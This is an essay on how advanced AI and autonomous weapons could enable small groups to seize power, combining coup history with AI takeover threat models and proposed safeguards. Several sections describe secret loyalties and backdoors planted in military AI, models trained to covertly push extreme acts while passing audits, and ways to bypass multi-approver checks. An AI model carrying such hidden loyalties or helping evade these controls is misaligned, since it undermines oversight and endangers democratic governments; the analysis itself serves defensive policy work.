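The experiments also mostly tested people one at a time, whereas a strike passes through several people, who might catch one another's errors or each assume that somebody else had checked. In the aircraft task, some of the wrong advice labeled a friendly plane as hostile, which is roughly how a plotter would want targeting software to treat loyal units. The cadets usually resisted the wrong advice when they could see the plane, but a missile crew that receives only coordinates could not see its target.

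## How many people past coups needed

No known coup has depended on AI-enabled forces, so the only evidence of how large a faction must be comes from coups carried out by human soldiers. Some of those factions were very small. On New Year's Eve 1981, eight to ten men began a coup that removed Ghana's elected government, while most of the country's army did nothing to help or stop them.

### Coups since 1950

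Much of the research on coups uses a list that Powell and Thyne (2011) introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They define a coup as an illegal, open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. They still update the list, and in August 2026 they added an attempt in Niger.

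*Coups and Regimes* counts 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. Success rates vary widely between countries. All 13 attempts in Venezuela failed, but 9 of 13 in Haiti succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, whose records start in 1945, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The successful coups make up about 54 percent of these cases if conspiracies are excluded and 41 percent if they are included.

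A new plotter should not expect even odds, because officers who think they will fail usually don't try. Sources disagree about whether the success rate is rising or falling. In 2016 Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful* cited Powell and Thyne's finding that it was rising. In 2017 the Pew Research Center, using another dataset, reported that it had fallen, and that only a quarter of the 24 attempts so far that decade had succeeded. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the coverage in Powell and Thyne's paper ended in 2010.

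Powell and Thyne's list gives countries, dates and outcomes but not troop numbers, so evidence on those numbers comes from accounts of individual coups.

### The smallest cases

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) takes three examples of the number of soldiers used in coups from a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin: 150 in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey and 10 in Ghana. The paper wrongly dates the Gabon coup to 1963 and calls it successful. Marshall's *Conflict Trends in Africa* dates it to February 18, 1964 and codes it as a failure. According to *The Barrel of a Gun* (1970), by the South African journalist Ruth First, the young lieutenants who led the coup held power for just under two days before French troops restored the president. About 150 men were enough to capture the president and the capital, but not to hold them against a foreign army.

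The Dahomey case is better supported. First also gives the number as sixty paratroopers, although later writers may have taken it from her. The University of Central Arkansas' *Dahomey/Benin (1960-present)* dates the coup to December 17, 1967. The paratroopers overthrew the president, General Christophe Soglo, who had himself come to power in a coup. Many more than sixty people were content to see him fall, because unions were striking against his spending cuts and younger officers wanted him gone.

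In *People power — Mark II — for Ghana*, Sunday Times reporters Meredith and Duodu counted eight men in the Ghana coup, not ten. *Ghana Armed Forces* (1983), an article in the West African magazine Talking Drums, gives the same number. The count of ten may include soldiers who joined early.

The table adds two more of First's cases. The size of Dahomey's army comes from Time's *Dahomey Sounds in the Night*.

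| Coup | Who began it | Size of the army | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabon, February 1964 | About 150 | About 600 | French troops reversed it within two days |
| Ghana, February 1966 | 500 | 10,000 | Succeeded |
| Dahomey, December 1967 | 60 | 800 in 1963 | Succeeded |
| Sierra Leone, April 1968 | Perhaps a dozen | One battalion | Succeeded, and civilians returned to office |
| Ghana, December 1981 | 8 to 10 | About three battalions | Succeeded |

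These were small armies in young states, and the same proportions would not apply to a large army. The troops near the capital mattered most. According to First, two bridges over the Nile command Khartoum, so the first unit to get its guns into position there controls Sudan's capital. When Colonel Mobutu took the Congolese capital with 200 men in 1960, nobody else in the city controlled a larger force.

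### Why officers wait

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coups are closer to coordination problems than to battles decided by firepower or elections decided by popularity. In his account, each officer's best choice depends on what the others will do. Most officers want to avoid a fight inside the army, so they join the side they expect to win.

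Suppose an officer who picks the winning side early gains one point, an officer who picks the losing side loses ten, and an officer who waits gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, joining it is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 10. This is positive only when *p* is above 10/11, about 91 percent. By the same arithmetic, resisting is better than waiting only when *p* is below about 9 percent. Between those two values, the officer does best by staying in barracks. The points are invented, but they show how a few dozen men can move through the capital while the rest of the army neither joins nor resists them.

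Coup plotters try to make success look certain, which Singh calls "making a fact". A radio broadcast is especially useful because every officer hears it and knows that the others have too. If it raises everyone's estimate of the coup's chances from 50 to 95 percent, the whole army has reason to change sides at once. Singh's argument also explains why coups by generals succeed more often than coups by sergeants. A general can call a meeting of commanders and send instructions through normal channels, so subordinates assume that others will obey.

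In Edward Luttwak's 1969 handbook on coups, as Quinlivan (1999) summarizes it in *Coup-Proofing*, a small group seizes power quickly, and then the rest of the government and the population quickly accept the takeover.

Singh's account is hard to test directly, because we know what officers believed during the decisive hours mostly from what they said later. An officer who secretly favored the losing side has good reason to claim that he was only waiting. But the account fits the rarity of coups in established democracies. Davidson and colleagues note that soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

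### A coup that succeeded: Ghana, 1981

A few days before Christmas, President Hilla Limann was warned of the likely date of the coup and the plotters' connection to Jerry Rawlings, a former air force officer who had led a coup in 1979. Meredith and Duodu report that Limann took no special precautions. On the night of the coup, he was guest of honor at an army dance at Burma Camp, outside the capital, and then went home to bed.

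Eight soldiers whom the army had dismissed for bad behavior then seized three armored cars. They drove around the camp calling for support and at first got little. When an officer tried to reason with them, they shot him dead. Several hours later, word spread that Rawlings was behind them. Troops then took the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station, and Limann's government collapsed without a struggle.

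Accounts differ on how much support the plotters had. Meredith and Duodu write that the men of Burma Camp backed them. The CIA's January 1982 intelligence report *Ghana* describes a small group of enlisted men who rallied to Rawlings while most of the military remained apathetic. In either case, the armored cars were not enough by themselves. Rawlings's name gave some soldiers a reason to think others would join, and the rest could stay out of it whether or not they liked him.

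Limann also made the coup easier. Talking Drums blamed him for failing to mobilize the armed forces against "about eight men". According to the CIA, his government had uncovered several plots that allegedly involved Rawlings but was afraid to arrest him because he was so popular.

### A coup that collapsed: Algiers, 1961

In April 1961, four retired French generals led by Maurice Challe seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up French Algeria. During the night of April 21, about 1,000 men of the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment took every strategic point in the city within three hours. At seven in the morning, the plotters announced on the radio that the army had seized control of Algeria and the Sahara.

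The plotters of the 1961 Algiers putsch presented their success as certain before it was. Several elite regiments joined them, but the commander in Oran refused and his counterpart in Constantine wavered. Some senior officers pledged regiments that never took part. The plotters also planned to land paratroopers near Paris, but French intelligence learned of the plan, and the government arrested several conspirators and closed the airfields around the capital.

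On the evening of April 23, de Gaulle spoke on television and radio and forbade soldiers to carry out the generals' orders. Conscripts, who made up much of the army in Algeria, heard him on transistor radios. Many refused to follow the rebels, and some locked up their own officers. Challe surrendered on April 26, and only one soldier is known to have died.

De Gaulle's speech gave conscripts both a reason to refuse orders and evidence that others would refuse too. Their refusal also shows the limits of controlling senior officers, because a general could promise a regiment but still needed its soldiers to go where he sent them.

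### Forces that guard against each other

Some rulers try to protect themselves by counterbalancing, which means keeping presidential guards, militarized police or other armed units outside the military's command. If the army moves against the ruler, another force can fight back.

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) used data on many countries' security forces and sixteen case studies to show that counterbalancing, or using separate security forces to check the military, makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. It could work by making it harder for plotters to coordinate several forces, or by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. The evidence mainly supports the second explanation. Members of a presidential guard, for example, may expect a new ruler to disband their unit, so they have more to lose by waiting out the coup.

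But counterbalancing did not reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. In *6+1 Questions*, which discusses her later book on 110 countries, De Bruin (2021) attributes the increased risk to resentment within the military. She also found that multiple forces make an attempted coup more likely to turn into a civil war. The Strategy Bridge's review of the book, *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, adds that coup attempts in general are not especially likely to become civil wars.

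Two of First's cases illustrate these risks. She thinks Algeria's army overthrew Ahmed Ben Bella in the 1965 coup mainly because he had tried to form a people's militia. In Ethiopia in 1960, the emperor's bodyguard rebelled, but it lost because the army, the territorial force and the air force were all still available to fight it.

De Bruin cautions that her book covers countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States. It also deals with traditional military coups, not with leaders who use their office to seize more power. Her results are therefore weak evidence about what a new American drone command would do, especially since that command would be inside the military.

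### When the units are machines

The eight men in Ghana had three armored cars and needed several thousand other soldiers to stand by. Machines would change how both the attackers and the bystanders behave.

Attackers would benefit mainly because their own units would not desert. Drones that accepted Challe's orders would have kept obeying them after de Gaulle's speech. Challe would still have had to supply the drones and get them across the Mediterranean, and having them would not have won over the commander in Oran. Some AI systems might also disobey. Davidson and colleagues point out that militaries may deploy systems that nobody trained on coup attempts, so plotters might not know in advance how those systems would respond. A simple attack drone is more predictable than a language model that may refuse an order as unlawful.

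Whether automated units would stand by during a coup depends on who can give them orders. A loyal commander with working access could send one against three armored cars in minutes, and it would not hold back until it was clear who was winning. That would make a coup like Ghana's much harder, unless the president ignored the warning, as Limann did. But if the plotters had already suspended the commander's account, the machines would sit idle. They would not arrest a disloyal officer on their own initiative, as the conscripts in Algeria did.

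Singh's coordination problem would then involve fewer people, mainly those who approve orders, run networks, manage accounts and sign software updates. They could still hesitate, change sides or wait to see who wins. Plotters might find it easier to persuade or threaten ten administrators in private than to win over thousands of troops by radio. But the government would also have fewer people to reach, and any one of them might be able to stop the operation. A false announcement of victory could still sway these people, but it would not affect a weapon that checks credentials.

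AI-enabled forces would also change counterbalancing, because machines lack the motive to resist that De Bruin found in soldiers, who want to protect their careers and fear that a new ruler will disband their unit. Two drone fleets can check each other only if different people can order them to act and neither side can disable both. Separate headquarters would provide little protection if the fleets shared a network or a supplier whose update could stop them. Requiring several parties to approve an order could restore some of the lost resistance.

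Ten is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum number of people needed for an automated coup. It includes only the men who started one coup, not those who joined them or those who could have stopped them. One person might be enough to start a coup with machines, but the total needed would still depend on how many others could block the orders.

Controlling the weapons also would not be enough to run the country. The day after de Gaulle's speech, French unions held a one-hour general strike against the putsch. Drones could have guarded the ministries and power stations in Algiers, but the generals would still have needed people to work in them.

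## How a small group might take control

Researchers have no automated coup to study, so they have written scenarios. The fullest analysis is an April 2025 paper by Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research institute. It describes four ways a small group could gain enough military force to overthrow a government. The group could get the armed forces to field machines that obey one person, build a hidden loyalty into military AI, seize control of military machines through a cyberattack, or secretly build new forces.

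The paper assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It makes no claim about how many people would want to seize power. It is useful because it shows the conditions each kind of plot depends on, several of which are not met in late 2026.

### Four routes to an automated coup

In the simplest route, which requires no deception, a head of state insists that military robots obey the commander in chief, and the armed forces field them in a hurry during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will obey some illegal orders.

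Blind obedience does not require advanced AI, since developers already design military AI to follow instructions and leave legality to the human operators, as Davidson and colleagues point out. But a small group would still lack a large number of armed machines that can work without those operators and are close enough to the capital to be used in a takeover. Paul Scharre of CNAS considers current drones largely remote controlled, according to Rodriguez, so a president who wanted to use them against Congress would still need the pilots. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports Dario Amodei's concern that, once drones no longer need pilots, there could be too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army.

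An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is covertly disposed to serve someone other than its lawful users. Unlike a backdoor, a secret loyalty would lead the system to find ways to help that person even in situations nobody had planned for. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. Once AI did most of the company's research, the head could instruct it to make the next generation of models loyal to them. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, until one of them helped to design weapons.

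That plot needs models that can judge when to act and when to hide, a development process that few people watch, and tests that fail to detect the secret loyalty. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) judged that basic backdoors were already feasible but that models still lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency for a sophisticated secret loyalty. That judgment may soon be out of date because models are improving quickly. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes language models trained to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician. They did so in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger the behavior, but secretly directing a drone fleet would be much harder.

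A cruder backdoor might be enough for a coup, though. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a drone that works normally until it detects a particular marker and then fails to attack. Plotters who could make the government's drones fail would need fewer of their own.

A cyberattack is attractive for a similar reason. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes, it can give the attacker control of a country's forces as well as disable them. The attacker would have to take over or disable many different systems at about the same time, then hold them while their owners tried to recover them. Davidson and colleagues think this would require a large lead in hacking ability. The attack would be easier if one company's AI had designed most military systems in a rush, because those systems might share flaws.

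Armed forces are already vulnerable to hacking, but the paper concluded in 2025 that too few of their weapons were autonomous for a hacker to gain a usable army. That still seems true of the United States. Someone who breaks into the network of a crewed tank battalion can cut its communications but cannot drive the tanks.

The secret build-up is the only route that needs no existing military AI. A group with far better AI than anyone else would have the AI design new weapons and robots manufacture them, so no human workers could report the project. A head of state might abuse procurement rules to build a personal guard this way. A company might openly build factories and general-purpose robots, then switch them to making weapons when the government tried to break up the company. The authors consider it riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to build weapons secretly from the start.

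This route is the furthest from present conditions. Raising an army still takes many people and a long time, and outsiders would notice. Robots can't yet replace those people. Vision of Humanity, a peace-research website, cites Stanford research finding that AI-powered robots still fail nine in ten everyday tasks.

Davidson and colleagues also describe a more conventional coup that needs no armed machines and is closer to what exists now. In their scenario, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few plotters break into it and make it tell everyone that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. Plotters in older coups used radio broadcasts for the same purpose, but here each officer gets the message from a system they trust for advice. Maven is already a widely shared platform, although its users rely on it for targeting and data, not for advice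 about who holds political power. Officers could also telephone one another, and a false message might expose the plot before it had persuaded enough people.

### What each holder could do

How a plotter might take control depends on the plotter's job. The table assumes a force with many more autonomous weapons than any country has today. Its entries are inferences from the powers each job now carries.

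| Holder | Could do alone | Would still need | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government or defense minister | Order forces to act or stand down, replace commanders, and demand software that puts the leader's orders first | Officers and operators to carry out the orders, and engineers to build the software | Commanders who refuse, courts, a legislature that withholds money, and suppliers |
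| Central command | Order or halt its own units, suspend subordinates, and set some rules for software | Engineers, account managers, crews, and the consent or inaction of other commands | Political leaders, other services, and whoever runs the networks |
| Field commander | Order or hold back units in one area, and change local settings | Crews, ammunition, and any data or links that come from headquarters | Headquarters, by suspending accounts, and nearby units |
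| Engineering team | Alter or disable software it maintains, perhaps unnoticed for a while | Someone with armed machines in the right place, and people who approve releases | Code reviewers, monitoring staff, and operators who disconnect a machine |
| Contractor's leadership | Order changes to a product, or stop a service the company hosts | Its own engineers, military staff who accept the update, and access to armed machines | Employees who refuse or report it, military testers, rival suppliers, and the government |
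| Supplier state | Withhold parts, data or updates, and limit services it controls | A local faction or its own troops, and companies that comply | A buyer with stocks or another supplier, and the supplier's own courts and legislature |

A head of government has the easiest path because little of it needs to be hidden. In an August 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson argued that a president could publicly demand obedient machines and present this as the way the chain of command has always worked. Davidson thought a robot army that did whatever the president wanted would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but was not confident that the text forbids it. Davidson saw an even greater danger in China and Russia because their leaders have already removed many of the checks on their power. A defense minister could make many of the same demands, but a head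 of government who objected could dismiss the minister immediately.

The leaders of a central command would have weapons and possibly some control of the software. The AXRP host, Daniel Filan, suggested that one admiral with loyal robots would need several other admirals to join in. Davidson replied that people who buy and set up the software might be better placed to tamper with it than people who plan operations. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could put both groups under one officer.

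Field commanders have less influence over software, but they already command armed units. Units near the capital could be enough to start a takeover. Headquarters might suspend the commanders' accounts within minutes, so they would need weapons that keep working without the central network, such as the drones that some Ukrainian brigades modify in their own workshops.

Banerjee and Aarne note that junior researchers at AI companies work directly on training data and models, and that their actions are less visible than an executive's. But an engineering team that disabled part of an army would have no recognized claim to command the rest, so it would be more useful as a partner to someone who had such a claim.

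A contractor's leaders can instruct such a team and may be able to override security rules, but they would have to keep the loyalty hidden for years. Davidson told AXRP that somebody might test an old copy of the model with better methods long after its release and discover what the company had done. The engineering would also be harder than the scenarios suggest, because hundreds of specialized AI systems would probably run the weapons. The company's model would have to gain control of enough of them without the military or other contractors noticing.

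Davidson knew of no weapons manufacturer that had used its own products to stage a coup. Soldiers had to operate the weapons, which came from several companies. Full automation would remove the need for those soldiers, and a single dominant AI developer could leave the armed forces with no independent supplier.

A supplier state could help a local faction by continuing to serve only that side. This would be easier than governing its customer directly, which the supplier would probably have little interest in doing. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers of AI systems in general, but add that a state whose attack was exposed could damage its diplomatic relations and face retaliation.

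Some of these holders would be much more dangerous together. A field commander with a few hundred working drones could not stop the rest of the army alone. But if an administrator with no drones locked out every other commander, the two might have enough force for a coup, at least for a few hours.

### How long a plot could stay secret

Automation would also help plotters by letting them tell fewer people. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who learns of a plot has an independent 5 percent chance of informing the authorities. The probability that all *n* of them keep quiet is then 0.95 to the power *n*, as shown in the second column of the table.

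| People who know | Chance of secrecy if each decides independently | Chance of secrecy if the risk varies between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 80% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% |
| 60 | 5% | 50% |
| 150 | 0.05% | 50% |

If each plotter independently had a 5 percent chance of exposing the plot, using machines to cut the number of plotters from 60 to 5 would raise the chance of staying secret from about 5 percent to 77 percent. The 5 percent risk per person is an invented figure, and the result is sensitive to it. With a 1 percent risk per person, a plot of 150 people would stay secret about 22 percent of the time.

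Independence is a strong assumption, because plotters recruit friends and members of their own unit, who tend to share grievances and fears. One arrest can also frighten several people into talking at once. The third column shows how much this could matter. It assumes that half of all groups are reliable and that in the other half each member has a 10 percent chance of informing. The average risk per member is still 5 percent, but a plot of 60 now stays secret about half the time, because the reliable groups never leak.

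The calculation should include people who heard the proposal and turned it down, since they can inform too. It leaves out people who help without knowing it, such as a mechanic who prepares drones for what looks like an exercise. It also omits intercepted messages and computer logs, which could expose a plot even if everyone kept quiet. A government that learns of a plot may still fail to act, as in 1981, when Ghana's president was warned and went to an army dance.

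### Why machines might not be enough

Drones need people to fuel or charge them, load their weapons, repair them and keep their networks running. This dependence is a serious obstacle to one person ruling a country through machines, but a smaller one to a coup that lasts a weekend. Crews might prepare the whole fleet before they understood what it was for, though they could still refuse to prepare it for a second flight. Davidson and colleagues expect robots to take over physical work eventually, which would remove the obstacle, but today's robots fail most household tasks and could not rearm a drone squadron. Maintenance offices will probably start using AI software sooner. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) expects militaries to adopt AI agents for logistics and maintenance over the next few years.

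Most armed forces also still consist mainly of people. Davidson responds in the AXRP interview that plotters don't need a majority. If 10 percent of the machines were secretly loyal to them and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10 percent could win. This depends heavily on what the 90 percent do. Designers may well prefer machines that stay out of domestic disputes because that seems safe, but those machines wouldn't help the lawful government either. Human soldiers often stay out at first too, but they can change their minds as the crisis continues.

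Experts disagree about how long people will remain central to combat. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) argues that in wars after 2030, any military that keeps humans in the loop, or even has them supervise, will lose. If that is right, governments will automate quickly whatever they think about the risk of coups. According to Rodriguez, Scharre also sees competition pushing militaries toward machine control, but expects it to be decades before war is too fast for human thought. The war in Ukraine fits Scharre's timetable better so far. After four years of intense competition, automatic guidance is common there, but pilots still choose most targets.

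Plotters who captured one service's machines would still face the other services. In the United States, they would also face National Guard units commanded by the 50 state governors. Separate services offer less protection if they all depend on AI from one developer, because a single flaw or hidden loyalty could affect them all. Using several independent suppliers would preserve most of that protection. Davidson conceded on the AXRP podcast that a company's plot would be much less certain to work if another company's AI controlled half the military.

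A successful plotter still has to govern. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that gave power back after discontent spread through society. Davidson thinks advanced AI might one day replace the people whose cooperation such a government needs, but expects that even a president with a robot army would use no more force than necessary, because public support would still be useful. The need for legitimacy would therefore limit a ruler somewhat, since a ruler who wants to look lawful needs an excuse to ignore a court or cancel an election, and each excuse gives officials and soldiers a reason to doubt the ruler's orders.

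### Trust in the machines, and quieter routes to power

In the AXRP interview, Filan suggested that plotters face another difficulty, which may be a reason to worry less. If an executive can hide a loyalty in a model, the same model might also have hidden aims of its own, and the executive would be about to give it an army. Davidson replied that the company could keep better tests for itself than outside auditors had, and might trust the results, but agreed that a company worried about this danger would hesitate to push its AI into the military. The danger would be less likely to deter a reckless plotter than a cautious one.

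Amodei warns about elected leaders as well as executives. *Automating the Kill Chain* quotes Amodei as saying that fully autonomous weapons greatly increase the risk of democratic governments "turning them against their own people to seize power". Amodei also considers such weapons legitimate for defending democracies, so the argument is about who controls them.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought paper, has since put more weight on gradual change. Hadshar told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that military takeovers remain a serious concern, but that robot armies were not the main scenario to imagine. Organizations with the best AI might instead turn the public against their opponents, or give other powerful groups what they want in return for not interfering. Hadshar also said that if AI stopped improving, extreme concentration of power would not be a great worry.

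80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives several reasons why power might stay dispersed. More companies could reach the frontier, AI research might not produce runaway progress, and competition could make capable models available to everyone. These would make it harder for one group to gain the exclusive advantage that hacking and secret weapons programs require. They would do less to stop a head of government who openly demanded obedient machines, because that plan relies on political authority, not on having better AI than everyone else.

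## Designs that require several parties to agree

Officers who captured an American nuclear missile base could not launch its missiles, because the crews need a code that comes from outside the base. Nuclear weapons are the oldest example of weapons that nobody in the field can use alone, and several proposals for AI-enabled forces resemble nuclear safeguards.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. The United States developed these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it had put nuclear weapons on allies' aircraft. At one German airfield, inspectors found a loaded plane with a German pilot in the cockpit and a lone 18-year-old American sentry on guard. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave in the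 plane without permission, and an inspector told him to shoot the bomb instead.

Later locks disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Designers also placed them deep inside the warhead, where a thief would struggle to bypass them.

The two-person rule guards against insiders by requiring at least two cleared people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to recognize a wrong or unauthorized step. The Titan II missile used hardware to require two people. Its crew had to turn two keys at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein 2018, *Two-man rule*).

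Such measures work only if people take them seriously. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the code that unlocked American missiles was eight zeros, though the Air Force denies it.

None of this restrains the president, who needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the research service considers legal doubts more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Defenders of the arrangement cite the need for speed, since a president might have less than ten minutes to decide during a Russian missile attack. But the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* dates the policy to 1948, before such missiles existed.

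The locks enforce the president's authority because only a presidential order produces a working code. War on the Rocks notes that several nuclear states give one leader the legal authority to order a launch while requiring two people at each step below. The same design in a drone fleet would stop a rogue colonel or a contractor's engineer, and it would strengthen the president's control. In *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher writes that earlier reforms addressed rogue commanders and mistakes, while today's proposals try to prevent an unwise first strike. One pending bill would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if war has not been declared.

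### How many approvers

Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should direct too many fully autonomous weapons. One way to do this is to keep the existing chain of command and give each junior officer a small group of machines, so that a general can move a large force only through human subordinates. That would restrain generals, ministers and heads of government, but it would lose much of the saving in staff that makes the machines attractive. Brandon Carr's advice to assign drones to the lowest levels would have a similar effect, though Responsible Statecraft reports that he wanted it to encourage innovation.

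The alternative is to let many machines act together only after several people approve the order. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring more approvers for larger changes of objective, and perhaps letting a court veto unlawful orders.

Suppose a country has five autonomous forces of equal strength. Each acts only if two particular officers approve, and no officer approves for more than one force. Someone who wants to direct three of the five needs approval from six officers. If the same two officers approved for every force, that person would need only those two.

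Suppose all five forces share a navigation program and accept any update with a valid signature, and one engineer can sign updates alone. That engineer might be able to send out a version that skips the approval check, and would then not need any of the ten officers. The plot could still fail in testing, or fail because the machines were in the wrong place. To bring the number of people needed back to six, each force's own officers would have to approve its updates, and they would need a way to tell what an update does. Auditors find that difficult even when they can examine a model's internals.

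Off-switches also affect how many people a plot needs. Davidson and colleagues want every autonomous weapon to have a remote off-switch that people control and that works without relying on the AI's own behavior. This is a good defense against a supplier's hidden loyalty. But if one administrator can switch off any of the five forces, the two officers of one force need only that administrator's help to disable the other four, so the plot needs three people. If either of a force's two officers can switch it off, but nobody else can, the plot again needs six.

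Requiring more approvers also makes it harder to get a lawful order through. In the table's illustrative example, each officer has a 90 percent chance of being reachable in time to approve a lawful order and a 5 percent chance of approving an unlawful one. These chances are independent from one officer to the next, and a plotter can ask every officer.

| Rule for one force | Lawful order goes through in time | Unlawful order goes through |
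|---|---|---|
| One named officer | 90% | 5% |
| Two named officers | 81% | 0.25% |
| Any two of six officers | Over 99.9% | 3.3% |

If a government needed all five forces at once, and each force required the agreement of two named officers, it would reach all ten officers in time in only about 35 percent of cases. Allowing substitutes would fix that, but it would also give a plotter more people to try to win over.

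A leader who appoints the approvers can also replace the ones who refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the third official in line carried out the order. Approvers will restrain a leader only if the leader can't quickly remove them, so a court or legislature probably needs some say in who they are.

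Nobody can collect two signatures for every target in a fast battle, and some machines must keep working after they lose contact with headquarters. A partial solution is to approve a mission in advance, with limits on area, time and targets. Blycha and colleagues would turn such limits into rules that software checks at each act, with a military mission plan treated as one set of these rules. Advance approval saves time during the battle, but it gives power to whoever writes the rules, and an order withdrawing approval may not reach a drone that has lost its link.

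### Several suppliers and outside checks

Davidson and colleagues also want militaries to buy autonomous weapons from several companies, so that no one company could stage a coup by subverting its own products. If two companies each equip two of the five forces and a third equips one, no company equips a majority. But if all three build on AI from the same developer, that developer might control all five forces. The safeguard therefore needs several AI developers as well as several weapons makers. It restrains contractors, and it also restrains supplier states if the companies come from different countries, but it does little to restrain a head of government who already commands all five forces.

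Using several suppliers makes it harder to get machines to work together, as the Navy found when its BlackSea drone boats clashed with Anduril's software. It also gives spies more companies to break into. If each of three suppliers independently had a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one being compromised would be about 14 percent, and the chance of two or more would be 0.7 percent. Using several suppliers therefore makes more sense for a government worried about a coup than for one worried mainly about leaks. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed making contractors justify restrictions on technical data, which could make it easier to bring in a second supplier.

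Government-owned definitions, with a reversible log of every change, would mainly restrain contractors and engineers. The definitions would take time to write. Kamien describes an effort in the 2010s to make official military definitions machine-readable, which ran into trouble because doctrine leaves room for interpretation and software needs exact terms. The log would offer protection only if someone outside the team making the changes read it.

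Outside audits restrain the same groups if they happen early enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress require AI systems to meet standards for robustness and oversight before the Pentagon awards a contract, because a system's design largely determines what overseers can do later. Suppliers would have to document known failures and representative training data. Davidson and colleagues would add tests by many independent groups. Inside the AI company, separate teams would handle different stages of development, and several people would review the code. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that anyone could detect later tampering.

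These checks would slow purchases and show more people how a weapon might fail. They also could not force a minister to act on the auditors' findings.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that for high-stakes work, governments should use only AI agents that refuse illegal actions. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get their bosses into trouble. Human officials have personal reasons to refuse, including the fear of prison. Because a machine has no such fear, the paper calls for building the duty to obey the law into its design. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the ordinary law of agency, which assumes that people acting for someone else must still obey the law.

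Only this proposal could restrain a head of government at the moment of an order, even if every human approver has given in. It would not restrain the people who train the machine, who could leave out the duty or add a secret exception.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) starts from the opposite view, that machines are tools that extend a person's will, so a person should be able to make a machine break a rule after understanding the violation and accepting liability for it. This is reasonable for a driver speeding to a hospital, but it gives little protection against someone planning a coup, who expects to control the courts afterward.

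Davidson and colleagues suggest training military machines to refuse illegal orders and, more tentatively, banning them from firing on the country's own citizens. Autonomous weapons could still fight abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human troops could put down a domestic rebellion. The ban is simpler than all of constitutional law, but plotters might tell the machines that the soldiers guarding parliament were foreign invaders.

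Refusals also make weapons less reliable. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that a weapon that wrongly rejects a lawful target could endanger the troops relying on it. The law of war is hard to turn into rules because it requires judgments that are difficult to calculate, such as whether civilian harm is proportionate to military advantage. Grimal and Pollard also consider whether a robot should refuse orders that seem immoral. That would produce more disputed refusals and give designers far more influence.

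Someone must also decide how a machine should interpret an unclear law. If it follows the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, that author could have secret intentions. Davidson and colleagues warn that if it defers completely to a committee or court, that body could stage a coup itself. If it relies on the text alone, a plotter may find a loophole. They recommend testing a huge range of unusual cases before deployment, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

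### An elected government's right to command

An elected government must be able to command its forces without permission from a machine or a company. Voters choose leaders partly to decide when to use force, and a fleet that can refuse orders gives its designers a share of that decision. The Wire's *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* calls it alarming that corporate safety teams now make such choices without a democratic mandate. If the fleet mistakenly refused orders during an invasion, the country could also lose its elected government.

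This argument is strong against letting a company decide privately what a weapon will refuse, but much weaker against limits that a legislature has enacted. An elected leader's right to command comes from the law, and soldiers must already refuse plainly unlawful orders. A machine that correctly applied the same rule would not take away any authority the leader legally had. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues add that democratically enacted law is a more legitimate constraint than private moral principles, and that courts can settle disputes about what the law means.

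A government may also still be able to defend itself when its machines refuse an order. If machines may not fire on citizens, for example, it can send soldiers against an armed rebellion, and they can judge the situation for themselves. The government loses time and perhaps some military strength, but keeps its right to command. This works only if it has kept enough human soldiers to do the job.

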